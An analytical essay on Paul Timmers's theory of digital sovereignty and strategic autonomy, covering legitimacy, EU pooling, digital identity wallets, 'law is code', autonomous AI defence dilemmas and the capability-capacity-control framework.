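# Paul Timmers's concept of digital and technological sovereignty

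## Paul Timmers and the meaning of state sovereignty

State sovereignty is a state's recognised authority over its own affairs. Since about 2017 European politicians have applied the word to technology, often to mean something more practical, such as Europe's ability to make its own chips or run its own cloud services. Paul Timmers, a Dutch scholar of digital policy and former European Commission official, separates the two ideas. He treats sovereignty as the goal of policy and strategic autonomy (the capabilities, capacities and control a state needs to achieve that goal) as the means. Others use the terms differently. The Center for Security Studies' 2026 policy brief *Unpacking European Digital Sovereignty* still calls digital sovereignty "highly ambiguous", and Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute wants the term to mean legitimate control.

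Timmers came to the subject from inside government. At the European Commission he served in the private office of Commissioner Erkki Liikanen, led the work on the first European e-government strategy in 2003, and later became a director responsible for laws and funding on cybersecurity, electronic identity, digital privacy and digital health. *Professor Dr Paul Timmers*, a profile by the British defence think tank RUSI, dates the directorship to 2011–2016, while the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that helps governments with digital services, says he was a director until 2017. He was a research associate at Oxford from February 2021 to February 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Paul Timmers*, and is now a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, according to TU Wien DIGHUM's *Paul Timmers*. He also joined the e-Governance Academy's supervisory board in June 2019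 and probably became its chairman in 2022, the date given in the e-Governance Conference's *Paul Timmers*. RUSI says he chaired the board from 2019 to 2025, but the Academy named someone else as chairman when he joined.

Timmers sets out his concept in two texts from digital humanism, a movement that began in Vienna in 2019 with a manifesto and aims to "shape technologies in accordance with human values and needs". Both appeared in open-access books from Springer. The first is a short chapter in the collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022) on how the design of technology shapes sovereignty. The second, *Sovereignty in the Digital Age* (Timmers, 2023), is in the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (December 2023) and explains more fully what sovereignty is. For Timmers, democracy and fundamental rights are ways of dividing power between citizens and the state, so they affect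 the sovereignty of both. This connects the movement's concern with human values to a theory of the state.

### The sovereignty gap

Timmers starts from the gap between states' aspiration to run their own affairs and the reality that limits them. He takes this idea of a "sovereignty gap" from Lucas Kello, whose book *The Virtual Weapon and International Order* (2017) deals with how digital technology disrupts the system of states.

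Timmers attributes the gap to three forces, which he described most fully in an October 2022 lecture reported in the University of Miami Institute for Data Science and Computing's *Paul Timmers on European Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age* (2022). The first is conflict between states. When the debate began, the tensions were between the West and China, between Europe and Russia, and for a while across the Atlantic. By the time of the lecture, there was war in Ukraine and people in the Netherlands were saving energy ahead of the winter. The second is digital technology, which changes how governments and democracies work. Much of it comes to Europe from American or Chinese firms. The third is global threats that borders do not stop, such as cybercrime, climate change and pandemics.

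Timmers also listed some symptoms: states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea do not follow the rules, new groups use cyber tools to upset the international order, and global platforms take over jobs that used to belong to the sovereign, such as identifying citizens.

The forces differ in kind, so a remedy for one part of the gap may do nothing for the rest. The rules of sovereignty exist, at least on paper, to contain threats such as a hostile neighbour. They don't exist to contain a virus, which can cross a border even if every other state respects it. A dominant technology firm falls somewhere between the two, because it answers to a government outside Europe.

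For the technological part, Timmers's 2022 lecture used an index of digital dependence from researchers in Bonn. The University of Bonn's *Europe's Digital Dependence Is Rising* (2026) updates that index. Between 2010 and 2023 the EU's score rose by 0.5 percentage points, while China's fell by nearly 11 and that of the US by 6. The EU's score barely changed, so the main development is the decline in the other two. On digital platforms, European countries depend almost entirely on foreign providers. The index measures dependence on foreign technology, which is not the same as lost authority, since a country can buy most of its software abroad and still have courts that its citizens obey.

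### Two kinds of legitimacy, three things to govern

Timmers draws briefly on history to define sovereignty. The Treaties of Westphalia (1648), which ended decades of war in Europe, placed sovereignty in the state. Jean Bodin had already described a sovereign with absolute and undivided power, both at home and in foreign relations. Thomas Hobbes joined rulers and ruled in a single body politic under a supreme authority. Jean-Jacques Rousseau then made that authority depend on the choice of the citizens, to whom the state owes something in return. Two of these ideas recur below: sovereignty is both internal and external, and it depends on somebody's acceptance.

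Timmers begins his definition with an idea from the political scientist Thomas Biersteker, that sovereignty requires both internal and external legitimacy. Internal legitimacy is citizens' acceptance of their government's authority, and external legitimacy is other states' acceptance of the state. Timmers gives Russia's refusal to recognise Ukraine as an example of a failure of external legitimacy. He discussed internal legitimacy in more detail in an interview, the e-Governance Conference's *Why is Digital Sovereignty Important for Governments?* (2022). Governments earn it by providing good services, by keeping democracy working so that citizens see that their voice counts, and by treating people fairly before the law. A government that used a biased algorithm to decide on unemployment support would put that legitimacy at risk.

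Timmers somewhat blurs the difference between a government being accepted and deserving acceptance. A censored population may accept a government that treats it badly, but the list in the interview is closer to reasons why a government would *deserve* acceptance. Timmers does not make democracy part of the definition (the 2023 chapter describes it as "one way" to allocate power between citizens and state), but most of his examples assume it.

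The second step is to identify what there is to govern. In *Sovereignty*, a set of lecture slides, Timmers (2022) describes state sovereignty as foundational, institutional and territorial. The 2023 chapter treats these as three "assets". Foundational sovereignty concerns power and who holds it. Territorial sovereignty covers whatever "belongs to us", which once meant mostly land and now includes digital resources such as health data. Institutional sovereignty concerns how a country organises its economy, society and democracy. Timmers then applies both kinds of legitimacy to each asset, roughly as follows.

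| Dimension | What it covers | Internal legitimacy | External legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | The arrangement of power, above all between citizens and state | Citizens accept the arrangement | Other states recognise it |
| Territorial | What "belongs to us": land, natural and digital resources, and by extension people, values and culture | Citizens accept the state's authority over these assets | Other states respect the claim to them |
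| Institutional | The organisation of economy, society and democracy | Citizens accept the institutions, including those that run elections | A matter for international relations and sometimes for dispute, as when one state's law reaches into another's territory |

The three dimensions come from a 2022 article by Christopher Bickerton and co-authors, which presents them instead as types of conflict. Rone, Brack and colleagues (2023) explain the original scheme in *Sovereignty in Conflict*, a book that continues the same research. Foundational conflicts are about who the sovereign is, institutional ones about how sovereignty takes institutional form, and territorial ones about boundaries. Rone, Brack and colleagues study sovereignty as a claim that political actors make in pursuit of their goals, and decline to say what it objectively is.

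Timmers has turned a typology of disputes into a list of what "belongs to us". This makes it much easier for a policy-maker to use, since they can check each item for threats. But the original typology treats the identity of the people as one of the things in dispute, whereas nobody can list what "belongs to us" without first deciding who "we" are. Timmers recognises this and leaves that question to political debate and judgement.

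The word "belongs" also raises a difficulty. In the interview, Timmers said sovereignty concerns what "we consider important for us, that belongs to us", and the examples included health data, intellectual property, mobile networks, energy grids and transport systems. All of these are important to a country, but it is less clear that they belong to it. Patients have a claim on their health data, companies own a great deal of intellectual property, and a foreign investor may own part of the grid. If importance were enough, any state, authoritarian or not, could claim authority over almost anything.

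Timmers offers no one-sentence definition of sovereignty in the 2023 chapter. He opens with the statement that states have autonomy in managing their internal affairs, which he calls a "highly simplified Platonic ideal image". He later allows that sovereignty may be an "essentially contested concept", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for ideas such as art or religion, whose proper use people argue about without end. His view can be summarized as legitimate, controlled authority over economy, society and democracy, though this is not his wording. The nearest wording is in *Reflections on Digital Sovereignty*, a public advice about the Dutch state, where Moerel and Timmers (2021) conclude that digital sovereignty covers not only a state's control over critical digital systems and their data, but also control over essential economic ecosystems, trust in the rule of law and the quality of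 democratic decisions.

### Whose sovereignty

Timmers generally uses "sovereignty" to mean state sovereignty. Individual sovereignty, by contrast, is control over one's own body, thoughts, preferences and choices. The two are connected through the state's internal legitimacy, because a state that seeks control over the same things will come into tension with its citizens. Authoritarian governments that suppress free speech are a clear example. The COVID-19 pandemic is a less clear one. Some people felt that the state had unjustly curtailed their freedom, and for some of them it lost legitimacy. Citizens and the state also share certain things, and digital identity is the standard example.

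In the e-Governance Conference interview, Timmers spoke of a balance between personal and state sovereignty; he does not rank one above the other. He pointed to tasks that individuals cannot manage alone, such as caring for vulnerable people and protecting the infrastructure behind democracy and justice. He expects countries to cluster by how they weigh individual rights against centralisation.

The European Union is harder to classify because it is not a state, but its members have pooled part of their authority in it by treaty. Timmers recalls that half of Europe criticised Jean-Claude Juncker, then President of the Commission, when he declared in 2018 that the hour of European sovereignty had come. Timmers holds that European sovereignty is real, "even if not always very strong".

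### The triple win

Many people would answer that sovereignty is a fixed quantity. A state that has to comply with EU law has less say over its own affairs, and whatever it loses, Brussels gains. Timmers replied in 2020 in a blog post, EU Cyber Direct's *When Sovereignty Leads and Cyber Law Follows*. The occasion was the revision of the Network and Information Security Directive, a cybersecurity law on which he had himself worked at the Commission around 2013. Pooling, he argued, can produce three gains at once:

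- Member states gain, because most of them are too small to protect their critical assets against global cyberattacks alone. Their national sovereignty is more credible when they work with partners.
- Europeans gain assets that they hold in common. Nobody owns the internet domain .eu or the planned European data spaces except the Europeans in the EU together.
- The EU gains external legitimacy, since other states take a capable union more seriously.

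Timmers's best example came later, with the EU's COVID certificate. It helped governments manage the pandemic at home, which in his view strengthened their internal legitimacy. It was also a common European asset that raised the EU's standing abroad. By his count, 65 countries recognised and copied it, and it reached over a billion people (the 2022 slides have "over 60 countries").

The figures support the third gain well but are little evidence for the first. Several member states required the certificate for entry to restaurants and other venues, so it was part of the restrictions that, by Timmers's own account, reduced the state's legitimacy with some citizens. The certificate may still have gained more trust than it lost, but the number of foreign adopters does not show whether it did.

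A deeper problem is that the objection and the reply are partly about different things. The objection is about authority, meaning who has the final say, while the first gain is in the ability to fend off attacks, which Timmers himself classes as a means. A small state could be far safer inside a common cyber regime and still have less say over its rules. Timmers can connect the two, because citizens accept a government partly for what it delivers, and a state that cannot keep its hospitals online will soon lose their trust. But then the claim is that pooling gives up some formal authority in exchange for legitimacy, and whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the case.

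Rone and colleagues give reason to think that pooling sovereignty sometimes damages internal legitimacy, which Timmers's definition requires. They identify pooling as one of two drivers of sovereignty conflicts, including conflicts *within* member states, because it makes it unclear which institution has authority over which. In Greece in 2015, for example, parliament passed legislation that supranational bodies had sanctioned, against the demands that voters had just expressed in a referendum. Pooling is not the only cause, since the other driver is the failure of political parties to channel social conflict. Undoing it does not end such conflicts either. In the same book, Christopher Lord traces how Brexit set the British parliament against the devolved parliaments, and parliamentary sovereignty against popular sovereignty.

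The reply seems to work best where states pool something new. No member state had .eu before the EU created it, and each kept its own national domain, so it is hard to see what any of them lost. The reply works less well where a state hands over a power that its voters already thought of as theirs, such as the power to set a budget. Timmers has become more careful. In 2020 he described EU sovereignty, "properly understood", as a triple win, but in 2023 he says only that the claim that member states lose out is "not always true".

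In the 2020 post, Timmers also found that the EU Treaties mention sovereignty only twice, both times about British military bases in Cyprus, so it could not serve as a legal basis for a cybersecurity law. He proposed amending Article 3 of the Treaty on European Union. Under his wording, the Union would build up its own sovereignty, provided that this "respects or enhances" its members' sovereignty and serves their shared assets and interests, "or strengthens the Union's position in the world".

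The wording is looser than Timmers's argument. "Respects or enhances" would permit measures that leave member states no better off, which makes two wins at most. The final "or" is also ambiguous. A court could read it as introducing a separate alternative, so that a gain in the Union's standing would be enough even if the member states lost by it. "And" would have been closer to his argument.

He also relayed a more modest proposal, which he credits to Thomas van Rijn, a former director in the Commission's Legal Service. It would amend two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 26, on the internal market, would gain the aim of safeguarding the Union's independence from third countries, and Article 179, on research, would gain the protection of knowledge produced by EU-funded work. Several other articles refer back to Article 26, so a small change there would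 affect them too. The proposal would give the Union no new competences, and Timmers accepted that it might not cover every area where he saw sovereignty at risk.

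## How digital technology changes sovereignty, and how law can shape the technology

Timmers's 2022 chapter is about how technology changes sovereignty, as legal acts such as treaty amendments also do. He thinks governments have more say over technology than they usually assume.

His argument starts from social construction, the idea that many things in everyday life are real only because people treat them as real, which the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann put forward in 1966. A banknote, for example, buys bread only as long as the baker expects others to accept it. The state is another example, and in 1996 Biersteker and Cynthia Weber published a book on state sovereignty as a social construct. This view fits Timmers's definition well because both kinds of legitimacy are forms of acceptance.

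Timmers then argues that technology constructs reality too. It creates physical objects and shapes perceptions. Many people, for example, saw the 1991 Gulf War as a series of cockpit images of targets in cross-hairs. Technology also shapes social facts, because software determines what people can do online, much as law does. If technology helps construct sovereignty, and people design technology, then policy-makers can insist on designs that strengthen legitimacy instead of taking technology as given.

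The word "construct" has two different meanings here. Acceptance directly makes a banknote money, while technology usually affects sovereignty less directly, by changing what people can do or are willing to accept. Cannon brought down castles, but they could not make the new ruler legitimate. This distinction doesn't undermine Timmers's practical conclusion, which depends only on the weaker claim that designs affect legitimacy and that somebody chooses them. His more radical suggestion, that technology could replace parts of the law, depends on the stronger claim that technology can create sovereignty in the way that acceptance makes a banknote money.

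### "Code is law" and "law is code"

The idea that software acts like law comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, explained it with the internet's basic protocols, which carry data without identifying its contents or sender. This makes speech hard for any government to control. The protocols protected people sending news out of Bosnia and also made it harder for the German government to stop Nazi speech, though no legislature had voted for either result. But engineers could make the internet easy to regulate by adding layers that identify users.

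Timmers reverses the slogan "code is law" to "law is code". By "law" he means the requirements that governments want to impose on the digital world, which he thinks should determine how engineers build technology. Privacy-by-design and security-by-design are familiar examples. He expects sovereignty-by-design to follow, with lawmakers and engineers designing law and technology together so that the result respects sovereignty.

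Lessig already held that people choose the code, and asked whether the public would have a role in the choice, so Timmers's position is less of a reversal than it sounds. Timmers mainly adds a reason for wanting that role, which is to protect the authority of the state as well as the individual liberty that concerned Lessig. These aims can conflict. For example, a layer that identifies every user would help a state enforce its laws but would end anonymity.

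De Filippi and Hassan (2018), in *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, use "law is code" differently from Timmers, to mean law written as software that enforces itself. They use copy protection to show what can go wrong. Copyright law has exceptions for uses such as parody and education, but software that blocks copying can rarely tell one use from another, so it blocks them all. In Timmers's sense, a court can still decide whether the software meets the legal requirement, but it has much less to interpret when the software is itself the requirement.

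### Who should issue a digital identity

Timmers's best worked example is electronic identity. Identifying citizens is traditionally a task of the sovereign (the French call it a *fonction régalienne*), but many people now log in to services, sometimes including public ones, with an account from Google, Facebook or Apple. A third possibility is self-sovereign identity, in which people hold their own credentials and decide what to show to whom. Timmers mostly raises these options as questions. Under his two kinds of legitimacy, they compare roughly as follows.

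| Identity | Internal legitimacy | External legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| State-issued | Gives citizens a reliable way to use public services, but does harm if the state uses it to watch them | Other states can recognise it, as they do passports |
| Self-sovereign | Gives citizens control over what they reveal; the state keeps a role where a service needs an official fact, such as nationality | Weak by itself, since a foreign authority will want to know who vouches for it |
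| Platform-owned | Makes access to services depend on a firm that citizens cannot vote out | May leave the state relying on a firm that answers to another government |

The EU has chosen a mixture of the first two. Its digital identity wallet is a mobile app that will hold a state-backed identity along with documents such as driving licences and diplomas. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), private companies may provide the app if a member state mandates or recognises it, but the identity inside must rest on the state's own records. The regulation's reasoning is that only national authorities can give high confidence that people are who they claim to be. Use is voluntary, and nobody may track a user's transactions without explicit permission. Very large platforms must accept the wallet when a user asks. (Timmers's 2023 chapter credits the Digital Markets Act with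 a similar duty; this one is in the wallet regulation itself.)

The wallet is also a good example of "law is code". In 2000 Lessig contrasted two designs for online certificates. One would let people prove a single fact, such as being an adult, and the other would reveal everything the certificate contained. He feared that programmers would have no reason to build the first unless the market or the law gave them one. The wallet regulation provides a legal reason, because under it member states should include methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a website confirm that a visitor is over 18 without learning anything else.

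The requirement has proved hard to meet. Every member state must offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. In early 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, found that no wallet had been deployed or certified. By mid-September three countries had "delivered", according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Three countries had applied for official approval by May, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. These are probably the same three, so "delivered" may not mean certified. Estonia only opened its tender in May and expected to need about a year to sign a contract.

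At the start of December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. In Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026), digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. EU law requires privacy, but the EU does not yet have a finished way to certify that the software provides it.

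### Territory, institutions and power

Identity cuts across all three of Timmers's dimensions of sovereignty, but digital technology also affects each of them separately.

In the territorial dimension, borders can apply even to internet domain names. When the United Kingdom left the EU, British people and companies with no other connection to the Union lost the right to hold .eu domain names.

Timmers prefers controls on who can access and use data, wherever the data are, to the more obvious policy of localisation, which requires data to stay on servers inside the country. He points to homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting them. If E(x) is the encrypted form of a number x, a simple scheme of this kind has an operation ⊙ such that E(a) ⊙ E(b) decrypts to a + b. A hospital could send encrypted test results to a foreign cloud company, which would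 add them up without seeing any individual result, and the hospital would then decrypt the total at home.

Timmers thinks such control would be enough to protect sovereignty, if the technology exists. That seems too strong. Encryption keeps data secret, but it doesn't stop the foreign company from cutting off the service or deleting the files, and complex calculations are still far slower on encrypted data than on unencrypted data. Localisation has a different weakness, since American law can require an American company to hand over data it stores in Europe. For health records, a country might reasonably want both encryption and a copy at home.

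Timmers's main example in the institutional dimension is the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. An open blockchain lets strangers record transactions without a central authority. Cryptocurrencies already bypass central banks, and in theory traders could bypass some of the work of customs or food inspection. States can respond with a permissioned ledger, which only a chosen group may run. A customs administration could then keep control and still get most of the blockchain's efficiency.

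Timmers describes transactions on open ledgers as "100% trustworthy", but at most this is true of the record itself. A ledger can show that nobody has changed a customs declaration since the trader filed it, but not that the container holds what the declaration lists. Someone with the authority to open the container still has to check.

Timmers thinks digital technology affects the foundational dimension most deeply, because it shifts power from states to a few large companies, from countries that lack the technology to those that master it, and to criminals and terrorists who can buy it cheaply. Companies also gain power in less visible ways, for instance by writing technical standards. Timmers mentions an industry alliance, led largely by American and Chinese firms, that may set the standards for handling information securely. Other governments would then depend on those standards even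 to protect their own secrets.

### Estonia and the Netherlands

Timmers uses two countries to show that technology can strengthen or damage internal legitimacy. Estonia is his example of technology strengthening it. In the 2022 chapter, he writes that Estonia based its e-government platform on blockchain, "which cannot be tampered with", for transparency.

This needs correcting. Estonian e-government relies mainly on X-Road, a system through which separate databases exchange data. X-Road signs, time-stamps and logs the messages that pass through it, but it is not a blockchain. Estonia also uses a blockchain-based technology called KSI to check the integrity of certain records and logs. KSI makes tampering detectable but not impossible.

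Timmers's broader point still holds after the correction. Estonians can look up which officials have viewed their data in several government databases, which is one of the things he thinks citizens want to know. But the legitimacy this brings comes from the combination of reliable logs, a website where people can read them and a law under which misuse has consequences, so a tamper-proof log that no citizen could see would add little.

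The Netherlands is an example of a government using an algorithm badly. The Dutch tax authority used one to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks, and it treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded that thousands of parents repay their benefits, often in full and over small mistakes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and Timmers concludes that it had lost its internal legitimacy. Timmers (2023) discusses the case in *Impact of AI on State and Government* alongside an Austrian system for the job market and a British one for children at risk.

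The resignation does not settle how much legitimacy the state lost, since Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again in the election two months later and he returned to office. Timmers defines legitimacy as acceptance by citizens in general, and by that definition the loss was small or brief. His judgement makes more sense if legitimacy means *deserved* acceptance. The loss was then serious, because the state had wrecked the finances of families who had done little or nothing wrong.

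He blames a strict bureaucracy and "blind politics" as well as the algorithm. The highest administrative court upheld the policy of full repayment until 2019.

### Two proposals for making law

Timmers ends the 2022 chapter with two proposals that he calls radical. The first is for lawmakers and technologists to draft a law together, and to continue until both sides are satisfied that the law and the technology are compatible. As far as he knew, nobody was doing this.

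The delays to the wallet suggest why involving engineers in drafting the law might help. Legislators fixed the wallet's properties in 2024 and left the detailed standards to later Commission acts. Engineers might have warned them how long certification would take.

But it matters a great deal which technologists take part in co-design. Timmers's 2023 chapter draws on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who found that large technology companies, at least in the United States, had in effect practiced co-design with government for years and had largely obtained the rules and designs that suited their profits. Public authorities would need engineers of their own, or at least some who don't work for the companies the law is meant to restrain.

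Under the second proposal, any law to safeguard sovereignty, for example on data, AI or cloud services, would include a chapter that funds research into sovereignty-respecting technology, with a budget and objectives. The law would also allow human oversight to be scaled back once the technology had passed a proper assessment. Timmers wants this only if the end result is better.

Even so, the proposal is hard to reconcile with his own account of legitimacy, which requires the authorities to be accountable. Besides catching errors, human oversight gives people someone to hear why their case is unusual and someone who must answer for the decision. A technology could pass an assessment because it makes fewer mistakes than officials do, and still provide neither. De Filippi and Hassan found this problem in copy protection, where the software enforces the general rule without its exceptions. Kallevik,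 in *Security and AI*, describes a related gap, in which humans remain responsible while authority gradually shifts to systems that can't explain their decisions.

A defender of Timmers could reply that human oversight also failed in the Dutch affair, and that a better system might have flagged the pattern of discrimination years earlier. This is a fair argument for adding technology but a weaker one for removing people, because people eventually exposed the injustice, and parents needed courts and a parliament to hear their complaints.

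Whether the proposal weakens accountability probably depends on the task. When a wallet proves that a customer is over 18, it replaces a clerk who looks at a card, and hardly anyone loses a right of appeal they would want. Flagging someone as a likely fraudster is a judgement about that person, so the state should keep human review however accurate the system is. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. A law on Timmers's model could scale back routine checks while preserving appeals and political responsibility. It would also have to specify who carries out the assessment and how oversight returns if the technology later fails.

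### Defence at machine speed

Human oversight may be impossible for some tasks. In the 2023 chapter, Timmers considers AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure that develop within milliseconds, too fast for any official to respond. If the state doesn't let an AI system act by itself, the electricity grid or payment system may fail, and citizens will lose trust in a government that can't protect them. But letting the system act means handing decisions to a machine that the state can't fully control. Timmers calls this a conundrum because states may need autonomous AI to rescue their sovereignty, but using it erodes that sovereignty in the long run.

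Timmers pointed out in 2019 that shutting down part of a grid to stop an attack means deciding which people to put at risk.

Autonomous AI creates the dilemma not just because it acts quickly, but because its designers often can't predict or explain what it will do in a new situation. Power grids also have fast automatic systems, with relays that disconnect whole districts within seconds when supply falls too far below demand. No official approves each disconnection, yet few people would say the state has given up its authority over the grid. Engineers and regulators agreed the rule in advance, and afterwards they can explain exactly why a district lost power. A state could reduce the problem with AI by allowing its systems only narrow, reversible actions, such as isolating a computer from the network. That would help less in the case Timmers has in mind, an attack that such actions can't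 stop.

In 2023 he wrote that no technology yet existed to keep humans in control of such systems and preserve political accountability. That is still true in late 2026, and AI agents have since become much more capable and more common.

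## Strategic autonomy as the means to sovereignty

To defend its power grid, whether with AI or simple relays, a state needs people who understand the system, enough equipment, and the authority to decide how to use both. Timmers calls this combination strategic autonomy. The 2023 chapter defines it by its purpose, which is to make and carry out decisions about "essential aspects of our economy, society and democracy".

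### From defence doctrine to digital policy

Timmers traces the term "strategic autonomy" to France and India. In French military doctrine it meant the capacities and capabilities to defend the country's sovereignty, which after the Second World War came to include the atomic bomb and the ability to project force anywhere in the world. In Indian diplomacy it meant independence from Beijing, Moscow and Washington. The EU also used the term for defence at first. A 2016 plan, which the think tank EPC quotes, described it as the ability to act with partners wherever possible and autonomously "when and where necessary".

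Timmers proposed a wider definition of strategic autonomy in a blog post for the University of Oxford (2018), a few days after Juncker's speech on European sovereignty. He defined it as the ability, "in terms of capacity and capabilities", to decide and act on what is essential to one's longer-term future in the economy, society and their institutions. He adapted the terms "capacity" and "capabilities" from the French institute IFRI, which had used them for defence. In the lecture slides *Digital Sovereignty*, Timmers (2020) replaced "institutions" with "democracy" but kept capacity and capabilities as the only two components.

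Timmers added control to his definition of strategic autonomy in stages. In 2019 he already wrote that states form partnerships to keep control of their most critical technologies, but he left the definition unchanged. Timmers and Dezeure (2021), in *Nederlandse strategische autonomie en cybersecurity*, a report for the Dutch Cyber Security Council, also kept the two-part definition, but they asked how much control a country had gained or lost over its capabilities and capacities in each case. By April 2022 control was the third part of the definition in *Strategic Autonomy Tech Alliances* (FEPS, 2022), a policy brief that Timmers wrote for the Brussels think tank FEPS. The 2023 chapter therefore confirmed a change that he had made at least twenty months earlier.

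The addition matters because a country can keep its knowledge and factories and still lose control of them. When the Chinese company Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka, the engineers and production lines stayed in Germany, but an owner in China could now decide their future. The EU built its satellite navigation system, Galileo, to stop depending on the American GPS. Timmers and Dezeure write that the EU then agreed in 2004 to use frequencies on which the US can jam Galileo without disturbing the American military signal. Europe therefore has the expertise and the satellites but does not fully control whether the signal gets through in a conflict.

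### Measuring the three Cs

Timmers explains the three components in everyday words and suggests proxies for measuring them. *Cybersecurity and Digital sovereignty*, a 2024 study by Timmers, Punter and Stolwijk for the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses the same components to assess the EU's position in cloud services and AI.

| Component | Meaning | Proxies (2023 chapter) | EU in cloud (TNO) | EU in AI (TNO) |
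|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What we know | Patents, skilled professionals | Reasonably strong | Great |
| Capacities | How much we can do | Investment, market share | Weak | Very weak |
| Control | The say we have over both | Shareholding, security scrutiny rules | Weak | Very weak |

The boundaries between the components are not very stable. The 2023 chapter uses skilled people as a proxy for capabilities, but the TNO paper treats Europe's shortage of cybersecurity staff as a capacity problem, because Europe has the knowledge but too few people to apply it. Similarly, the chapter uses market share as a proxy for capacity, but the TNO paper treats the rise of non-European cloud providers, from 65% of the market in 2019 to 75%, as evidence that control is eroding. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but two analysts could score the same fact under different headings, and any total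 would then depend on who did the scoring.

This affects the single indicator that Timmers and colleagues suggest, which multiplies the three scores:

autonomy = capability × capacity × control

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a country gets 0.9 for capability in AI and 0.2 each for capacity and control. The product is 0.036, while the average would be 0.43. Multiplying fits the idea that excellent researchers are of little use without computers to work on or control over the results. It also makes the indicator very sensitive, since rating control at 0.4 instead of 0.2 doubles the product. The authors would score each item in a "Cybersecurity Bill of Resources", an inventory that includes people, procedures and laws as well as hardware and software.

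They don't propose to measure sovereignty itself because, in their view, it has no single definition and its foundational, territorial and institutional sides can't be compared on one scale. In *Digitale soevereiniteit bij de Rijksoverheid*, a statement to the Dutch parliament, Timmers (2025) nevertheless called strategic autonomy legitimate, measurable and steerable. It is measurable if a government accepts the proxies. Even then, no measurement can show whether more autonomy has produced more sovereignty, so that remains a matter of judgment.

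A critic could also object that the definition leaves its most important words, "essential" and "our", undefined. Timmers raises this himself. In 2018 he called the choice of essential aspects subjective, and in 2023 he answered that both words depend on who "we" are and how we interpret sovereignty, which is a matter of judgement. That seems fair, since a definition of "national budget" doesn't specify what a government should spend money on either. But it means that any measurement of autonomy depends partly on what a government counts as essential. Using the same data, a government may find that it is fairly autonomous if it counts only defence and the power grid, but probably not if it adds social media and office software.

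### Who makes the language models

Timmers told the Dutch parliament in February 2025 that 70% of AI language models came from the US and that China was catching up very fast. He did not say whether the 70% referred to the number of models, their users or their revenue. The US share could differ a lot between these measures, because a few models have most of the users. In late 2026 the strongest public models are still American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese.

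Counting AI models by nationality is less informative when their weights are open. A European hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own servers has considerable control over it, because the developer can't withdraw it or see the patients' data. But the hospital can't make the next version and may not be able to tell whether the training left hidden flaws. It has some control but little capability, which is the reverse of Europe's usual position in AI.

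Timmers also said that "we" lose 16% of our AI PhDs to the US, without giving a source or specifying whether "we" meant the Netherlands or Europe. According to the TNO study, 60% of AI technology leaders in the US come from abroad and a third of those come from Europe, which would make about one in five European. Both figures suggest that European knowledge adds to American capacity. The TNO study sees the competition for staff, which some of its experts think American capital is winning, as a sign that Europe lacks control. It comments on Europe's lead in regulating AI that "referees do not win games".

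### Four ways to pursue autonomy

The 2023 chapter describes four approaches for a country that is short of capabilities, capacities or control: autarky, risk management, partnership with like-minded states, and global common goods. Countries can combine the last three.

Autarky means doing everything at home. China's "dual circulation" policy, which aims to build up domestic strength, tends towards it. Timmers thinks only the US and China could attempt autarky, and that even they would lose by it, because specialisation across countries is more efficient. He cites an estimate by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association that the global chip industry costs about a trillion dollars less than self-sufficient supply chains would. The estimate assumes that every major region builds its own full chain, so Europe's share of the cost would be smaller. The association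 represents American chip companies, which gain from open trade. But most countries could not afford self-sufficiency even if it cost much less than the estimate.

Most countries relied on risk management from the 1970s until recently. They protected their systems as well as they could and accepted the remaining risk because they believed globalisation would keep supplies flowing. This approach is cheap in normal times, but the pandemic exposed how much they depended on foreign suppliers. It also works only if somebody assesses the risks. Timmers reported to parliament the Dutch Court of Audit's finding that the central government had not assessed the risks of two thirds of its most important public cloud services.

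In 2019 Timmers examined how AI affects this approach. Defenders can hardly manage without AI. The New York Stock Exchange reportedly faced half a trillion attacks a day, of which 30 to 40 had consequences, and no human team could pick those out. But the necessary monitoring may intrude on employees and citizens, and operators may blindly trust a decision that the system can't explain, or leave responsibility to the machine. Some risk also remains. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit many British hospitals and may have cost lives, and Timmers asks how many deaths are acceptable before the state's legitimacy is in danger.

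Most of these problems would arise under the other approaches too, since a wholly European security system would also have to monitor traffic. The question about deaths is specific to risk management, because a state that chooses this approach decides beforehand to accept some harm.

In a partnership, like-minded states pool knowledge, production and decisions in critical technologies, and each gives up some freedom to decide alone. In his policy brief for FEPS, Timmers (2022) found that such alliances existed only for semiconductors and cloud. He thought Europe could launch others in cybersecurity, quantum technology, secure mobile networks and supercomputing, but AI needed more careful thought first. Like-mindedness also extends to ethics. In 2019, Timmers had warned that other countries might see Europe's AI guidelines as a tool of trade policy, as some already saw its data protection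 law.

The main weakness of partnership is that partners change. In 2018, after Britain had voted to leave the EU, the other member states discussed excluding it from full membership of Galileo because of a possible "loss of strategic autonomy". Britain lost its part in developing the encrypted service and then withdrew from the system. The US is a harder case because Europe depends on it for much more. In his 2025 statement, Timmers mentioned that Vice-President Vance was threatening to end support for NATO if Europe kept troubling American companies with its digital laws.

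Partnership also leaves Europe dependent on countries outside the partnership, such as China. Timmers suggests that mutual dependence can reduce the danger, because each side has something to lose. This may be true, but the TNO paper lists it as a question that still needs research.

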